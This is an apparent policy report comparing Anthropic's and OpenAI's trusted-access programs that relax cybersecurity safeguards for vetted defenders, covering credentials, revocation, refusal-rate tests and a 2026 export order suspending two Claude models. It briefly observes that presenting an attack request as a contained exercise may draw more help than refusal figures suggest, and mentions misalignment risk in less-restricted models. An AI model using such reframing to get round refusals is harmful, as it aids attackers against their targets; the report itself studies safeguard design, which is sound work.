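The added condition matters for a holder that changes without misbehaving. If a defence contractor bought an approved security firm and the firm's work shifted to intelligence agencies, nobody at the firm would have broken a rule, and the October wording would give Anthropic no clear ground to review its access. Yet Anthropic says it is more cautious about such organisations when they apply. Unlike OpenAI's biology terms, Anthropic's program page does not require holders to report such a change, although the terms that applicants accept might.

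Access will usually end in more ordinary ways, when a workspace falls out of compliance or an administrator removes someone. Anthropic can limit how long a credential works if an administrator forgets to cancel it. Suppose a tester creates an API key on Monday 2 November 2026 and leaves the company on Tuesday, but the administrator forgets to cancel the key. Under the seven-day rule for Defense Access, the key can work until the following Monday, six days after the tester left.

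Defense Access stops accepting API keys on 15 December. Anthropic recommends replacing them with the method described in its *Workload Identity Federation*. The customer's own login system confirms the identity of a piece of software, and Anthropic checks that identity against rules the customer has set, then issues a temporary token. Anthropic says the token lasts 600 seconds by default, so one issued the day before the tester left would have expired within ten minutes. A key created shortly before the change should lose its reduced safeguards on 15 December even if some of its seven days remain, because the grant applies only to workspaces that meet the current conditions.

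Applicants for the upper tiers attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but on the same page Anthropic requires both tiers to have API keys turned off in the console. The stricter rule should apply in the console. Grants from before October are the loosest, since their holders keep their existing terms on older models and Anthropic's help page for the old program sets no limit on how long a key can last.

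| Grant | Rule on keys | How long the forgotten key can work after the tester leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access until 15 December 2026 | Expiry within seven days | Up to six days |
| Defense Access from 15 December 2026 | No API keys; ten-minute tokens by default | No time |
| Red Team and Specialized Access, console rule | API keys off | No time |
| Red Team and Specialized Access, application rule | Replacement at least every seven days | Up to six days, if the company cancels the old key when it replaces it |
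| Old single-level grant on older models | No published limit | Until someone cancels it |

Short-lived keys limit only part of the damage. If the administrator also forgets to remove the tester's account, the tester may be able to sign in and create another key, or use Claude in a browser. Ten-minute tokens have the same weakness if the company's login system still trusts a machine that the tester controls. Red Team Access reduces this risk by requiring company-domain accounts, which a company usually closes when somebody leaves, and single sign-on in the top tier lets the company close all of that person's access at once. Defense Access has neither condition, and it is also the tier without a seat limit, so a forgotten account there is less likely to be noticed.

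### No end date and no interval for re-vetting

Anthropic gives no expiry date for grants on the program page or in the September email, and it publishes no interval for rechecking holders. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood in June 2026, contain no clause on the program. Applicants accept separate program terms in Anthropic's Verification Portal and can download a copy there. Those terms could include a renewal date, but a laboratory or company planning a long project would not find it on the public help pages, which also give no notice period before a withdrawal and no way to contest a withdrawal.

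As far as the public record shows, these approvals have no expiry date. The old ones would have lapsed as Anthropic retired the models they covered, but the tiers include future models. Researchers therefore don't have to reapply with every release, but their approval also extends to models that may be much better at attacking systems than the ones Anthropic had in mind when it approved them.

The evidence behind an approval can go out of date while the grant remains in force. To qualify, a small testing firm must show a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past 12 months. Anthropic evidently wants this evidence to be recent when the firm applies, but under the published rules, a firm that qualified in October 2026 could lose both certified testers by spring and still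 have its grant when the next model is released.

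## OpenAI's Daybreak tiers and the switch on each request

Unlike Anthropic's program, OpenAI's Daybreak requires a person using the company's coding tool to switch on the reduced safeguards before making a request, and requires software that calls one of the newest models to ask for them each time.

Daybreak grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI started in February 2026 for a limited group of defenders. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company widened it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could also examine compiled software for malware without the source code. On 10 August OpenAI split the program into two tiers, described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models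 with looser safeguards, for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vulnerability research and authorised attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had faced high refusal rates, and that OpenAI had just delayed its next flagship model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities.

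### Approval, enabling and activation

A company administrator must apply for access. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-verification company, then checks the business, and OpenAI decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. The confirmation lists the approved models, the people who may use them and the part of the company's account where they may do so. One approval covers both ChatGPT and the API, whereas Anthropic requires separate applications for its app and its API. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Approval alone changes nothing for the company's users, because OpenAI leaves the Daybreak controls off.

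An owner at the company then chooses who gets access. For staff who sign in with ChatGPT accounts, the workspace owner turns on a tier for a role and assigns that role to the approved people. For software, the owner of the company's API organisation turns on a tier for a project, a subdivision with its own keys. OpenAI doesn't allow this in the default project, and someone who owns only the project can't change the setting. The two routes are separate, so turning on a tier for a project doesn't give staff access in ChatGPT.

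OpenAI tells workspace owners to turn both tiers off in the workspace-wide default before turning one on for a role. It also asks them to review the roles a person holds directly and through groups. For a related setting, access to the Astra model, OpenAI warns that one role can keep the model available even when another turns it off. If Daybreak permissions combine in the same way, a manager who moves an analyst off the security team may have to remove several roles to end the analyst's access.

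Whoever sends a request chooses whether to use Daybreak access. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a toggle in the model picker turns on reduced refusals, and it is off by default. In the command-line version, a user types /daybreak or adds a setting for unattended runs. Software sets the access_programs.cyber field to standard, daybreak_blue or daybreak_red. Choosing a value doesn't change the model or add to what the company may use. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a request returns an error if it needs Daybreak access that the sender lacks.

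Suppose a bank with Blue approval employs two analysts, and only one has the right role. Both ask Codex to reverse-engineer the same piece of malware. The standard safeguards apply to both by default, and only the analyst with the role can relax them, by turning on a toggle. He can turn it off when he goes back to ordinary programming without losing his eligibility.

The toggle mainly protects against accidents. A coding agent that does mostly routine work can do it under standard safeguards, even though its user has access to looser ones. The toggle protects much less against a thief or a dishonest employee, who can turn it on as easily as anyone else. OpenAI's instructions don't require the user to give a reason or get a colleague's approval before turning it on, both of which Anthropic planned to require for staff access to model weights. Computer administrators use a stricter version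 of the same idea, in which elevated rights expire after a set time.

### When a request leaves the setting out

In the API, the switch has sometimes been on by default. OpenAI explained at the August launch that customers picked a tier through the model's name, such as gpt-daybreak-blue, in a project with Daybreak enabled. There was no separate switch then, and the access_programs.cyber field came later. By early October, a request that left the field out automatically got reduced safeguards if the model belonged to the Blue tier and the project had authorisation, so anyone who wanted the standard safeguards had to ask for them.

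In practice, this meant that every request from an enabled project could run with reduced safeguards, including requests from a program written by someone who had never heard of Daybreak. The exposure was modest because OpenAI asks customers to reserve enabled projects for internal security work. But like the flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the arrangement exempted traffic because of where it came from.

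OpenAI reversed the default with GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI explains that from Terra on, a request without the field gets standard refusals, whereas earlier models used the highest Daybreak tier available. Older models keep their old behaviour in places that have no toggle. A company with Red approval could therefore send the same request from the same project to GPT-6 Sol and to Terra, omit the field from both, and get reduced safeguards only from Sol. OpenAI recommends setting the field explicitly. The API also returns the field, with an empty value when a request has fallen back to the standard safeguards, so a customer can at least log which requests ran under a grant.

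The new default seems clearly better. If a programmer forgets the setting now, the request is refused, and a researcher who has just waited for approval will notice at once. Under the old default, the same mistake created an exemption that nobody had chosen and that might go unnoticed for months.

The extra steps give researchers more ways to fail. A request can meet standard safeguards because the key belongs to another project, a toggle is off, or the owner changed the setting less than 15 minutes ago. On Terra, standard safeguards also apply to any request sent through Chat Completions, an older route into the API. OpenAI suggests that new customers test their access by asking an approved model for a working exploit, on their own machine, of a known 2025 flaw in React, a popular web framework. Even then a refusal is ambiguous, since the request may have reached a limit that the grant doesn't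 lift. The form of the refusal offers a clue, because OpenAI says that its system-level safeguards, which correspond to the misuse classifiers, block a request, slow it down or pass it to a different model, while the model itself refuses in an ordinary reply.

### Which models each tier covers

Daybreak changes different safeguards on different models. The table gives the position at the end of November 2026, as OpenAI set it out.

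| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception in organisations that have Red approval | Reduced refusals |
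| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing holders only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

A Blue holder's advantage shrinks as new models come out. OpenAI included GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Blue when it released them on 22 September, but a week later it released GPT-6.1 Sol with standard safeguards for Blue holders. It did the same with the GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software releases. A defender with Blue access must choose between the newest model and the fewest refusals. Anthropic did the opposite and included future models in its tiers. OpenAI's practice gives defenders less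 capability, but it avoids applying an old approval to a more dangerous model.

The exception in the Blue column applies when an organisation has Red approval. A user enabled only for Blue can then get reduced refusals on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra by turning Daybreak on. An owner who gave a junior analyst Blue to keep him away from offensive work on Astra would therefore have limited him less than the label suggests. In November, OpenAI was working on bringing reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers generally, so the exception may be a step towards that. The exception doesn't cover the GPT-6.2 models, where reduced refusals require Red itself to be on for the request.

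GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest limits. An organisation must get the separate approval and pass a check of its security setup. Everyone who uses Red must work in an organisation or workspace that enforces single sign-on, which lets a company control logins centrally. For GPT-6 Cyber in the API, OpenAI by default adds an IP allowlist, a list of network addresses from which it will accept requests, so a thief who copied a key would also have to send requests through the company's network. A project that stores no data generally also needs an arrangement called Private Safety Processing. That fits OpenAI's warning, which Tarre reported in April, that it might limit its more permissive models where it could see less of the user or the purpose.

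For other Daybreak models, a stolen or forgotten API key could work for much longer than one of Anthropic's seven-day keys. Since 10 September, OpenAI has let customers set an expiry date for a project key, and administrators can enforce a maximum lifetime for new ones. Under the onboarding guide, customers decide whether to use either. A key created without an expiry date stays linked to an enabled project until someone cancels the key or turns Daybreak off for that project.

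### What OpenAI's refusal test measured

In August OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards in place and 2.0% through Blue, which removes the system-level safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. When one prompt asked for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored cookies, only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it.

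Removing the system-level safeguards therefore made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself declined them. OpenAI had to train a different model to get the answers. This makes the choice of model an effective way to limit a grant. OpenAI can reject a call to GPT-5.6-Cyber from an organisation without Red approval, without judging what the request is for. An attacker who steals a Blue account also gets little extra help with requests like these. Anthropic's tiers keep the same model and loosen the safeguards around it, so a mistaken setting could expose much more than turning on Blue did for Sol.

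This protection depends on the ordinary model continuing to refuse, and OpenAI's other results give some reason to doubt that it will. On ExploitBench, a test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best in the standard setting, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though it declined 98% of the requests in the refusal test. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The likely reason is that the benchmark presents a contained task with a known flaw, while the requests in the refusal test are openly for attack tools. If so, a Blue holder who presents a request as a contained exercise may get considerably more help than the 2.0% figure suggests.

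The Next Web interpreted the figures as a change in compliance, not intelligence. That is mostly right for the refusal test, but OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks. It outperformed Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits and at judging how severe new ones were. Sol did better at finding vulnerabilities and reporting on them, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at every task, which OpenAI's post contradicts.

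A refusal rate also shows only whether a model answered, not whether any code in the answer works. It doesn't distinguish a penetration tester from an intruder, so the 95% figure for a legitimate researcher applies equally to anyone who gets into that researcher's account. OpenAI describes no attempt to rephrase the refused requests, which is the first thing an attacker would try. It also doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were about 200, the gap between 1.5% and 2.0% would be a single request.

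The test also doesn't show whether Blue is worth having, because all its prompts came from advanced security work and OpenAI offers Blue for defensive tasks such as investigating an incident. To measure Blue's value, OpenAI would have to count how often the safeguards stop those tasks with and without the grant. OpenAI chose the prompts and scored the answers itself, so an outside evaluator using different prompts might get quite different numbers. The models would probably still rank in the same order, because the gaps between them are large.

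### A grant that ends with its model

On 5 November, the day it released GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the API model gpt-5.5-cyber-preview on 1 February 2027. The expiry date applies to the model rather than to each user, so everyone with access loses it on the same day, whatever stage their work has reached, without OpenAI reassessing any of them.

The notice lasts 88 days, which is generous for this kind of model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants of them, but it can withdraw a model with "preview" in its name on as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. A laboratory could therefore lose a preview model partway through a long project. OpenAI advises against using such models for important work unless the customer can switch to another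 model quickly.

The effect of the expiry on holders depends on their other approvals. An organisation with Red access can move to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused far less in OpenAI's test, and so gains broader access. OpenAI recommends moving to another cyber model, but none is available without Red approval, so a holder approved only for the old model may have no replacement. Some individuals hold Red access as an exception. If that exception covers only GPT-5.5-Cyber, they could also be left without a cyber model, because individuals can't apply for Red.

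The date applies to the API, and OpenAI gives no date for existing holders who access GPT-5.5-Cyber through Codex. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but doesn't say whether this includes cyber models. If it does, large customers could negotiate the end date.

### The contract's limits on use and credentials

OpenAI's software controls which model a customer can call, and a contract called the participant addendum covers what the customer may do with it. The terms below are as of August 2026, when the addendum still used the name Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI has since replaced the application form with *Request Daybreak Access* and may have changed the terms too.

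OpenAI grants access for "Approved Use Cases", which it defines as legitimate, defensive and authorised security purposes. This covers nearly all of the security profession, including authorised testing and vulnerability research, but excludes uses that cause harm, disruption or unauthorised access. The customer's answers on the application form are part of the contract, and the customer must report material changes to them in writing. A company that applied to study malware and then took up penetration testing would probably still be within the approved use cases, but it might well be in breach if it didn't report the change.

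OpenAI's rules are less clear about work for clients. OpenAI lets customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, and it lists penetration testing among the uses of Red. Yet the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from the internal work that Daybreak covers, and the help page sends companies with outward-facing work to a separate partner program. A firm whose whole business is testing other people's networks would be wise to get a written answer before it starts. Anthropic is stricter at the start because it requires separate approval for each service, but its published rules do explain how such a firm can get approved.

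The addendum also defines the access credentials as the organisation's ID, its API keys and the IDs of users OpenAI has approved. The customer may give access only to staff with "a valid need", and is responsible for everything done with the credentials. It can't share them with third parties, and can't sell or share the capabilities without OpenAI's written consent. If it suspects that someone has used the credentials without permission or for another purpose, it must tell OpenAI immediately. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its discretion.

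The condition about need is stricter than anything the software enforces. An analyst who transfers to the payroll department has no valid need from that day, but his access continues until a workspace owner changes his roles. The addendum doesn't say how soon the owner must do that or how often to check. The customer does have a financial reason to be careful, because it must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim because someone used the credentials in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

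Customers can also restrict the task themselves. OpenAI recommends running security agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and specifying which systems and actions are authorised. Alex Goller of Illumio, a security company, praised this advice in Infosecurity Magazine's report, adding that "enforcement lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". For example, a hospital can let its testing agent connect only to a copy of its appointment system, a limit that holds even if the model would attack other systems.

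Government users get narrower terms, which limit the access to defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment, or infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. The terms exclude general corporate security and commercial product development, even for approved contractors. A defence company could use its government access to protect a ministry's network but would need an ordinary Daybreak grant to protect its own network. OpenAI now asks at the start of the application form whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one.

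These terms come closest of any Daybreak has published to a task-bound grant, because the permission depends on a particular mission, but they have no end date. When a mission finishes, the contractor loses the right to use the access for it, yet the accounts keep working until the contractor reports the change or OpenAI finds out some other way.

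## How users lost Daybreak access in 2026

The publicly documented removals from Daybreak involve individual users, who apply in their own names and only for the Blue tier. OpenAI ended their access for three known reasons, none of which was misuse.

| Cause | Whose change set it off | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| The paid plan lapsed | The user's | Restore an eligible plan and request access again |
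| Account security fell short of the standard | The user's, or OpenAI's when it raised the standard | Fix the setup, verify identity again and wait for a review |
| OpenAI's verification process had a fault | OpenAI's | Verify again as OpenAI's email instructs and wait for a review |

### A lapsed plan

Individual access requires an eligible paid plan. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user wrote that OpenAI had emailed them on 7 July 2026 to say it had removed their access only because they no longer had such a plan, and to invite them to restore one and ask again. The user said they bought the Pro plan and submitted the identity documents OpenAI had accepted before, but several attempts ended with a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support said it could not override the result, and the user cancelled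 the subscription and moved to Claude.

OpenAI may have had an undisclosed reason for the rejection. The original removal is still hard to justify on security grounds, because a missed payment doesn't make a researcher less trustworthy or their account easier to steal. OpenAI could have paused the access and kept the approval on file until the user paid again. A long gap in payment might call for a new check, since the account could change hands in the meantime, but OpenAI publishes no grace period for short gaps.

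### The hardware-key rule

Other users risked losing access because OpenAI raised its security standard. In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June. This setting replaces passwords with passkeys (cryptographic login credentials) or physical security keys. At that stage OpenAI accepted passkeys stored in software. Organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing.

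In July OpenAI tightened the rule. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 12 July that individuals without a hardware-backed passkey by 1 September would go back to default model access. OpenAI repeated that deadline on its help page in August, and Yubico (2026), an OpenAI partner that makes such keys, announced on 1 September that the requirement had taken effect. By November, however, OpenAI gave the deadline for existing users as 1 October. It doesn't explain the difference, but most likely it gave existing users another month and required a key from new applicants in the meantime. Someone who read the July report had 51 days to meet the original deadline and 81 to meet the later one.

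The passkey rule is a form of re-vetting after a change of standard. The holders had done nothing different, but OpenAI now required more of them and checked whether they complied. The new requirement covered the account, not the person's job or planned work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity checks, which connect a real person to an account, from the key, which protects that account at later logins. A holder who had left the security profession could therefore meet the new rule by buying a key. The deadline worked as an expiry date for anyone who did nothing, so a working malware analyst who missed it would lose access.

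The security key must meet the current FIDO2 standard, keep its credential on the device and let OpenAI verify its model during registration. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. According to OpenAI, Advanced Account Security also disables passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. A user who loses every security key can start recovery with a saved recovery key and must then wait 48 hours. Support can't reset the login, so a thief can't talk an agent into doing it, but a user without a recovery key may lose the account for good.

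Some holders could not comply because OpenAI doesn't offer Advanced Account Security on accounts that an employer manages or that belong to a company's verified domain. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes this happening to a user who had held access since April through a work address. By their account, Support suggested a personal address, so they opened a new account and completed the identity check, but got the same rejection message. As the deadline approached, their old account could not meet the new standard and their new one had no approval. Organisational access was another option, but only if their employer chose to apply for it.

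### The fault in OpenAI's verification process

On 19 August, several individuals reported on the forum that their Blue access had disappeared. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a reply in OpenAI's name blamed a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users" and told them to look for an email about verifying again. OpenAI wrote on its help page that it had corrected an issue in its verification process and "removed access from affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts". It called this its own error and apologised.

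OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the fault did. If it gave people access without a proper check, removing them until they verified again was the cautious response, and some who then failed may never have qualified. If it only damaged the records of valid approvals, OpenAI made people prove their eligibility twice. The help page makes the first explanation slightly more likely, because a company that had repaired damaged records would normally restore access.

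In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing access without warning after it had worked for more than a month. By the user's account, support confirmed that a technical fault was the cause and told them to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Outsiders can't tell which result was correct. OpenAI's published policy was to review affected users under its current requirements, with no promise to restore access, so it allowed this outcome either way.

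### The route back

By late November, OpenAI gave individuals who had lost access through a plan or security change this procedure:

1. Read the notice to find out which requirement changed. If it concerns some other eligibility or policy decision, follow the instructions in the notice instead.
2. Sign in to the Daybreak page for individuals and correct the problem listed under "Your eligibility".
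3. Follow the remaining steps there. A user who lost access over account security must also complete identity verification again.
4. Wait for the review. Correcting the settings does not restore access automatically, and reapplying does not guarantee approval.

Repeating the identity check helps protect against account theft, even though OpenAI says a user can remain identity-verified while it suspends their access over account security. While an account's protection is down, a thief could take it over and register their own key. A new identity check connects any new key to the original person. This reason is much weaker for someone whose plan lapsed while their security settings stayed in place.

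Users must have the paid plan and the hardware key before they can start the identity check, so they may spend the money and then fail it. In August OpenAI wrote that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals", although on the same page it told users affected by the fault to reapply. By November it had dropped that sentence and allowed another attempt where the verification process offers one. In its rejection message, OpenAI tells users who suspect a mistake to contact Support, but Support still can't override a decision, grant access or explain the checks behind a result.

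Another user in the thread about the work account asked only whether OpenAI had correctly recorded the result of Persona's identity check. They had saved a log of the traffic between their browser and OpenAI, which showed their account and plan as eligible before and after the check but the verification as failed. The user accepted that this did not prove they should have passed. According to the user, Support kept answering that it could not override results or hear appeals. OpenAI has good reason to keep its criteria secret, since an impostor could use them to prepare, but comparing Persona's result with OpenAI's record would not reveal them.

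### What organisations agree to

Organisations join under the participant addendum, whose August version gives them less protection than the help pages give individuals. The addendum requires them to report only material changes, but its next sentence makes failure to report a change in any of the application's information a material breach of both the addendum and the main services agreement. The person who signs also promises to report inaccuracies immediately and in writing. The application form covers the organisation, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use, so even an unreported change of contact could technically be a breach. OpenAI is unlikely to end a contract over that, but a careful customer would report it anyway. A customer moving towards riskier work has more reason to keep quiet, because a report could prompt OpenAI to reconsider the customer's access.

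The clause on ending access lets OpenAI take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business. This includes suspension and termination without a refund, even if the customer has not breached the terms. Anthropic also makes the decision itself, but ties it to activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can also take milder steps, such as asking for more documents or adding conditions, which would suit a customer who has done nothing wrong but whose circumstances have changed.

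The addendum sets no notice period, does not require OpenAI to give reasons and offers no appeal. A customer would have to look for such rights in the services agreement, or in a separate agreement if it uses the models through Amazon. Individuals can expect a notice identifying the requirement they no longer meet, although several forum users said they learned of the August removals before any email reached them.

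### Removal for misuse

OpenAI does not appear to have published any figure for users removed from Daybreak for misuse, or to have named a case. It has publicised bans on other accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that used AI for phishing and scripting and overlapped with known hacking groups, but those bans came before the trusted-access program existed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement in a case involving covert influence operations.

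When OpenAI launched the program, it said that automated monitors would detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and that trusted users would still have to follow its usage policies. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a GPT-5.6 user's behaviour can trigger an automated review of their other conversations, and in some cases a manual review that may end in suspension or a ban. OpenAI hasn't explained how it adapts this process to Daybreak, where requests that look suspicious are often part of a user's ordinary work.

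Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the misuse signals work. No cases are public, which could mean that nobody misused the access, that OpenAI missed the misuse, or that it removed people quietly. OpenAI has said that it planned to admit thousands of people, but not how many it has investigated, removed or reinstated. Outsiders could learn a good deal from those three numbers, and publishing them would not help an attacker avoid detection.

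### False removals and late removals

A security researcher who loses access by mistake keeps the ChatGPT account and its chats, but may lose the model's help in the middle of an investigation. If OpenAI revokes access too late, a thief or dishonest holder can keep using the model, and the people harmed are the attacker's targets. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* quotes OpenAI's warning that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model itself acts against the wishes of its users or developer.

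Whether OpenAI should remove a holder depends on the probability p that the holder is misusing the access, the harm H from leaving a misuser in place, and the harm C from removing a legitimate holder. Removal is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). If H is 90 and C is 10, in the same unit, OpenAI should remove a holder once the probability of misuse passes 10%. If it could restore a wrongly removed user within a day, C might fall to 1, which would lower the threshold to about 1.1%.

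A reliable way to regain access is therefore a security measure as well as a courtesy, because it lets a developer suspend people on weaker evidence. When the route back may fail, as OpenAI's may, each mistaken suspension does more harm, which gives the developer a reason to wait. The calculation also suggests stricter treatment for Red than for the individual Blue users in the documented cases, because Red's specialised models do far more of the offensive work and H is higher.

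OpenAI has already reduced the effect of mistakes on ordinary users. Its *Cyber Safety* describes an earlier arrangement in which a flagged account could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and a plan to check individual requests instead in most cases, so that a mistake affects only one request. Daybreak holders benefit less from this change because their grants remove some of the checks on individual requests, so decisions about the whole account matter more for them.

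OpenAI could return their doubtful accounts to standard safeguards, keep the approvals on file and have a person review each case within a few days. By contrast, affected Blue users had to restart verification in August, with no assurance that an earlier approval would count.

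## The June 2026 order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also end trusted access by acting against the developer. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American organisations it had vetted for defensive security work. Two weeks later, the department let a chosen group use one of the models again, and on 30 June it withdrew the order.

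### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On the public Fable 5, classifiers diverted requests involving biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers) to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its first users were organisations that already had the earlier Mythos Preview, such as the partners in Project Glasswing. Other security firms could not yet apply because the broader trusted-access program was still only planned.

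Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. The order covered both these organisations, which held access grants, and Fable 5's users, who were ordinary customers under full safeguards.

### The letter and its legal basis

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, though some reports called it a White House directive. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement had no end date, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties,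 according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell a single company, in private, that it needs a licence. It has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips to China, as Just Security notes. Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

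- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model, but the shutdown appears to have taken longer. In a log published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute got a normal reply just before 9:58 pm and an error a minute later, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The 90 minutes may have run from a later conversation.

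### Why a limit by nationality reached everyone

To apply the order exactly, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and legal status. It could have kept serving Fable 5 to a US citizen in Ohio, and to a French citizen there with permanent residence, because the export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons. It needed a licence to serve a French citizen in Ohio on a temporary work visa. On the letter's wording, it apparently also needed one to serve a US citizen living in Paris, because Lutnick had restricted exports to any destination. An internet address might have shown that the last user was in Paris, but neither an internet address nor a passport would have shown which of the two French citizens was a permanent resident.

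In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's explanation is that the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This is a narrower claim than having no records. Anthropic presumably knew the immigration status of its own employees, whom the order also covered, but it has not published what records it held on customers. The explanation is easy to believe for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

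Anthropic knew which organisations had access to Mythos 5 and could have asked each one to confirm who was using it. That would still have taken days, and a list of employees would not have been enough. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that requests also reach a model through internal tools and autonomous agents. If a bank's software sends every request with the same API key, Anthropic cannot tell which employee's work prompted a given request. Because a mistake carried criminal penalties, suspending everyone's access first was the safe choice. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic considered readmitting organisations with only American staff on their teams the following week.

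A developer can withdraw access selectively only by attributes that it recorded when it granted access or has time to collect, and that it can match to incoming requests. If it has recorded a bank's name, approved model and workspace, it can cut off the bank, the model or the workspace in an evening. It cannot cut off only the bank's foreign staff unless they already have their own workspace. OpenAI faced a similar gap when it began to require hardware-backed passkeys, but it gave users weeks to register one, while Commerce gave Anthropic hours.

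Recording nationality in advance would have allowed a narrower suspension, but developers would hold sensitive data on many people whom no order ever affects. The practice would also make excluding people by nationality much easier. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

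### What security teams lost

More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director on 14 June. They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director who now runs an advisory firm, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She argued that the suspension left them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models.

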